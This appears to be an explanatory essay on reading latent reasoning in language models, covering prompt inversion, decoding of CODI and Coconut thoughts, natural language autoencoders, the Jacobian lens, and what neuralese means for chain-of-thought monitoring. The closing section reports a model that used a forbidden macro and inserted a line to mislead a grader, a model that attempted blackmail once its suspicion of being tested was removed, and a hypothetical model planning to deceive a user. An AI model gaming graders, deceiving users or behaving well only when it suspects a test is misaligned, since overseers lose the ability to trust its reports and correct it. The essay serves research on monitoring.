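The difference $D$ between two prompts' hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some choices of weights give the two prompts different states. Randomly chosen weights therefore make $D$ zero with probability zero, and gradient descent does not change this. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) stresses that the result depends on this finiteness.

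The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. With 5,120 coordinates of 16 bits each, there are fewer possible states than prompts of 5,000 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last state. Such collisions appear to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none. They defined a collision as two states within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest two in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

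Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It tries different first tokens until one produces the observed state at the first position, keeps that token, and does the same at the next position. In a test on GPT-2, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. But it needs the states at every position. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

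### Why recovering the input is not enough

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is correct about the input, but it reveals little about what the model has computed from that input. The theorem that hidden states determine the prompt also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Likewise, recovering a maze's description from a hidden state does not show whether the model is leaning towards the left or the right.

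*Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more worrying example. Given the same request for secure code, two models with different training could form opposite plans, one to write secure code and the other to deceive the user. Inverting either model's hidden state would produce the same request. The two plans require different models because a single model with fixed weights forms only one state from a given request.

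The theorem covers prompts made of tokens, and it is unclear how far it extends to latent thoughts. A similar proof may well be possible for Coconut, because the question determines every thought, with no sampling in between, and each thought is a smooth function of the weights. But the proof would show only that each thought could come from only one question. If a model used six thoughts, all six would translate into the text of that question, so the translations would not show how the reasoning progressed from one thought to the next.

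A latent thought may not be enough to recover the one before it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, only for restricted ones such as language. Two different latent thoughts could therefore lead to the same next state. SipIt would not work here because it tries the tokens of a vocabulary one by one, and a latent thought can be any vector. If a method adds random noise to its thoughts, the question no longer determines them.

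### Three grades of undecodability

Most of these obstacles show that a state may not be translatable into a single token. This is the weakest claim and often the easiest to establish. It applies to an even choice between "left" and "right", the facts about Anna and Ben, and a signal that lowers confidence, although a short sentence can describe each of them.

Present tools may also be unable to decode a state. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens found sensible predictions in earlier layers. A failed decoding is therefore weak evidence about the state itself, especially if the tool can produce only lists of tokens.

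Any hidden state can be written as text, because someone could write out all 5,120 coordinates in digits. The strongest claim, that a state is undecodable in principle, is therefore false if taken literally. Together with the model's weights and the earlier states, the digits would be enough to reproduce everything the model did next, but they would explain nothing. A more useful claim is that no text short enough to read conveys everything that later steps use, which may be true of some states. If each of 5,120 coordinates carried just one independent bit that later steps used, a translation would need at least 300 tokens, and ordinary prose would need several times more because it is so predictable.

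No one has shown that real latent thoughts are this dense, and some appear much simpler. Aswal and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-2 on logic puzzles and found that about a dozen dimensions accounted for nearly all of a thought's measured influence. A few sentences might be enough to describe what those dimensions contribute.

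## How much of a latent thought can be read in practice

Latent thoughts are easiest to read in small models that solve arithmetic problems, because researchers know what the intermediate results should be, and most of these are single tokens. Larger models and less structured tasks need other tools, whose results are harder to check.

### Numbers in CODI's thoughts

In late 2025, researchers trained CODI on Llama-3.2-1B with six latent thoughts and tested it on problems that take three steps. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens gave a high probability to 8 in the third thought and to 16 in the fifth. Across 1,000 such problems, the two intermediate results had high probabilities at these positions even when the model's answer was wrong. Most of the other tokens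 had low probabilities and were hard to interpret.

The researchers then replaced individual thoughts with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate results. When the results differed, accuracy fell notably if the third or fifth thought was replaced, but replacing any other thought had no effect. When they put a new second result into the fifth thought, the model sometimes gave the answer that followed from it, much more often than after a random replacement.

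In a further test, they hid the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact questions. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so the thoughts on their own seem to contribute almost nothing useful beyond those results.

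But the model also relies heavily on the question. On GSM8K, it scored 41.6% with latent thoughts and 36.7% when it had to answer immediately. The decoded numbers are successive results of one calculation, not alternatives.

### Recovering a whole solution

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tried to recover complete solutions from the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI, each trained with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B as base models. It tested only arithmetic because the models rarely needed their latent thoughts on logic puzzles, so a pattern decoded from those thoughts may not be one the model uses.

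Their first method starts from a known correct solution. It takes the ten tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for each thought, then works backward from the answer, checking that the inputs to each step appear before its result. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top ten tokens for one of Coconut's thoughts included 3 and 10, and 30 ranked first for the next thought. The list for a later thought included 5 and 8, 40 ranked first for the one after that, and the list for the last thought included 70.

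When GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, this method found a valid solution in its thoughts 65% of the time, or 93% if the inputs could also come from the question. For the other three models, the rates were 65–71% with numbers from the question and only 8–17% without them, because their thoughts usually contained results but not inputs. Solutions taken from unrelated problems matched at most 8% of the time, so the length of the lists alone doesn't explain the matches. But allowing numbers from the question makes the test easier, to the point that a one-step problem passes even if the thoughts contain nothing.

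The ten tokens can also be a small part of what the logit lens shows. For three of the models, they typically cover at least 90% of the probability, but for CODI on Llama it takes about 5,000 tokens to cover 90%.

The second method does not need a known solution. It looks for a calculation that could have produced the highest-ranked whole number in each thought, then checks that calculation by changing one of the inputs in the question. For example, if Carmen solves six crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 60. Each step gets three such checks.

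Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from GPT-2 with Coconut if each step had to pass one check, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Coconut on Llama was much harder to read, with rates up to 49 points below those for GPT-2. In summarizing all four models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report success for a majority of correct predictions in the abstract, but for "nearly a majority" in the results section.

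The checks show that a thought changes with the question as expected, but not that the answer depends on the thought. The replacement experiments on CODI provide some evidence that it does. The method recovers a solution less often when the model's answer is wrong, so a failure to recover one could be a useful warning sign. But this also means that the method explains least when the model has made a mistake, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

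Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that both training methods use written solutions, which may be why the thoughts are readable. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might represent its steps differently.

### Using the readings to correct a model

If a reading is accurate, we should be able to improve a model by editing its thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026) tried this with Coconut and CODI on models of three and eight billion parameters. It first trained a linear map from latent thoughts to the hidden states that follow written steps. The mapped thoughts were much closer to those states than the original thoughts were, which the study takes as evidence that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. However, the latent thoughts and the hidden states come from the same question, so the map could succeed partly by reproducing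 what they share.

The study then moved thoughts towards the mapped states, or adjusted them in several other ways. Every edit improved accuracy, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2%, was on GSM8K using Coconut with Qwen3-8B. That edit nudged an early thought in a direction meant to make the correct answer more likely, so the gain is weak evidence that anyone has understood the thought.

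The study's other causal tests are hard to reconcile with its description of early thoughts as "causal hubs". Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting all the thoughts from one problem into another changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95%. The edits show that thoughts can affect answers, but the answers seem to depend mostly on other information.

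### Describing a vector in sentences

A list of tokens cannot express "probably left, but possibly right". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes whole sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training minimises the error, and the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

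$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing $\bar h$ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a hidden state as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state, which gives a score of 0.3–0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the score rises to 0.6–0.8. Anthropic reports that the descriptions also become more informative during training.

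The descriptions can reveal plans and beliefs that affect what a model does. For the poem about the carrot, the tool described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model's next line then fit the edited plan.

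In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The descriptions from before it answered mentioned the reward and presented both odd and even answers as still open. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference produced more odd numbers. This shows that the model represented the reward and that this affected its answer, but not that it worked on both answers in parallel.

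### When the description is a plausible story

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme of a text were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about people or other named things and 24% for specific details. One description of a passage on Korean history included a historical source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions.

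Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two models do not seem to have developed a private code based on hidden patterns in the wording.

Researchers trained two versions of the tool on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, one using ordinary summaries and the other using deliberately false descriptions generated by Claude.

| First trained on | FVE at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
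|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed hidden states almost equally well, although one version's descriptions contained hardly any true claims. Reinforcement learning improved the ordinary version's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

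One possible reason is that nearly all the descriptions, including the false ones, correctly quoted the last word of the text. A version trained only on the part about the last word reached a score of 0.67. Another possible reason is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always described recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means a recipe. Paraphrasing would not expose such a code, because the paraphrase would still be about dogs.

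The experiment used a small model and little data, and the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. But the researchers could check the descriptions only by comparing them with the text the model had read. A latent thought has no such text apart from the question itself, so a false account of the reasoning could be much harder to notice.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids this problem by not writing descriptions at all. It measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model says, now or later. For layer $\ell$, it averages these effects over 1,000 texts:

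$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how the hidden state at position $t$ affects the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ converts it into the coordinates of the last layer, and the usual unembedding then turns the result into token scores. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

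The lens gives every token its own direction in the hidden state. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden state and left everything else unchanged. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

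In 50 similar questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept made the matching new answer the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. This timing also makes it less likely that the spider direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8".

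The same lens can follow several steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. An ordinary model can therefore do some sequential reasoning before it writes any tokens.

### A small share of the activity

The paper uses the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's hidden states, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

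However, variance is a poor guide to importance. In one experiment, the researchers averaged hidden states from many prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China. They split the average into its J-space part and the remainder, then used each part to swap one concept for another in 90 questions.

| Part exchanged | Share of the vector's variance | New answer became the most likely |
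|---|---|---|
| J-space part | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space in later layers. For these questions, the answers depended mostly on the small readable part. A natural language autoencoder's description could therefore explain 70% of the variance and still miss the part that determines the answer.

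Much of what lies outside the J-space concerns grammar and bookkeeping, but some of it guides behaviour. When the model read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed its answers to questions about the language. For example, when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

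The model can also break lines at the right length without any count appearing in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the count appears there, and changing it changes the answer. The paper concludes that the J-space supports reporting and flexible reasoning, while more automatic processes can bypass it. Removing the J-space's ten most active directions across many layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or sentiment classification.

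The paper's title comes from this division. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. The comparison is about how information is used, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

Content outside the J-space may still be readable. Each J-space direction stands for a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several words to express. Its output, like other lists of tokens, does not show which concepts belong together. At some positions, the researchers could not make sense of the list.

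### Whether the readable part holds alternatives

In a test in the paper that bears directly on superposition, the researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted average of the embeddings of two countries. Like Backour, they then tracked how well the mixture survived from layer to layer. As the weights varied, the hidden state moved smoothly between the two countries in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly from one to the other. Even the most ambiguous mixtures usually ended up near one of the two countries, although which one depended on the sentence.

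This is further evidence that ordinary models collapse mixtures of embeddings, but the lens can also show several concepts at the same position. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six appeared at a given comma across the middle layers combined, but only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, the first few were enough for nearly all 80 words on the list to appear, including those the model had not reached yet. The lens was apparently showing the category through its members, as a general idea of animals might activate "whale", "fish" and "horse" together.

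The number of visible words therefore does not equal the number of separate thoughts. The model could represent two concepts at once when told to, but had difficulty doing so while also solving a multi-step calculation. In a counting task, "forty" appeared with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. These could be competing estimates, or one approximate quantity that resembles several number words. Removing one number at a time could help distinguish between these explanations.

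These experiments used ordinary Claude models, which do not feed latent thoughts back as input. One could in principle apply the Jacobian lens to a latent reasoning model, but the lens's averages would have to come from that model's own latent thoughts. Concepts without a single-word name might also be more common in those thoughts.

### What is at stake for monitoring

Developers rely on written reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do. According to Hashim, OpenAI said in 2025 that monitoring chains of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour during training. The same year, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called readable reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Neuralese, which people cannot reliably read, could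 replace written reasoning.

Written reasoning is already incomplete. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The model gave no reason for this in its output, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its hidden states presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

The Jacobian lens has also revealed unspoken suspicions. In a test designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. With the directions for such words removed, the model said it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on its suspicion. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns against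 relying on the lens alone, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

The concern became more urgent in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

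A model's depth limits how many reasoning steps it can take before it must write something down. If Astra can take at most twice as many as GPT-4, it should still have to write out much of its reasoning on long problems. But depth sets only an upper limit, so a better-trained model may do more with the same number of layers. A short plan to deceive someone also may not need many steps.

Critics replied that the precedent matters even if this change is small. Hashim explains that some want a norm that no company should ever give up monitorability for better performance, and they see any move in that direction as "crossing the Rubicon". Pachocki's figure concerns how far OpenAI has gone, so it does not rebut the objection that OpenAI should not have started.

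The debate is also separate from the question of superposition. A model with recurrent depth could use each round to improve a single candidate, so if Astra uses recurrence, that would not show that it reasons over several alternatives. A limit on depth also does not limit how many alternatives one vector can hold, since a model without loops can hold "rabbit" and "habit" at the same position.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) offers a possible compromise, in which a model reasons in latent thoughts that are then translated into readable text. The text would help a monitor only if it accurately reflected the latent thoughts, which neither fluency nor a good reconstruction score would establish. A better test would be to remove one option from a latent thought, such as the tunnel in the maze, without otherwise signaling the change to the system that produces the text, and check whether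 the tunnel also disappears from the text.
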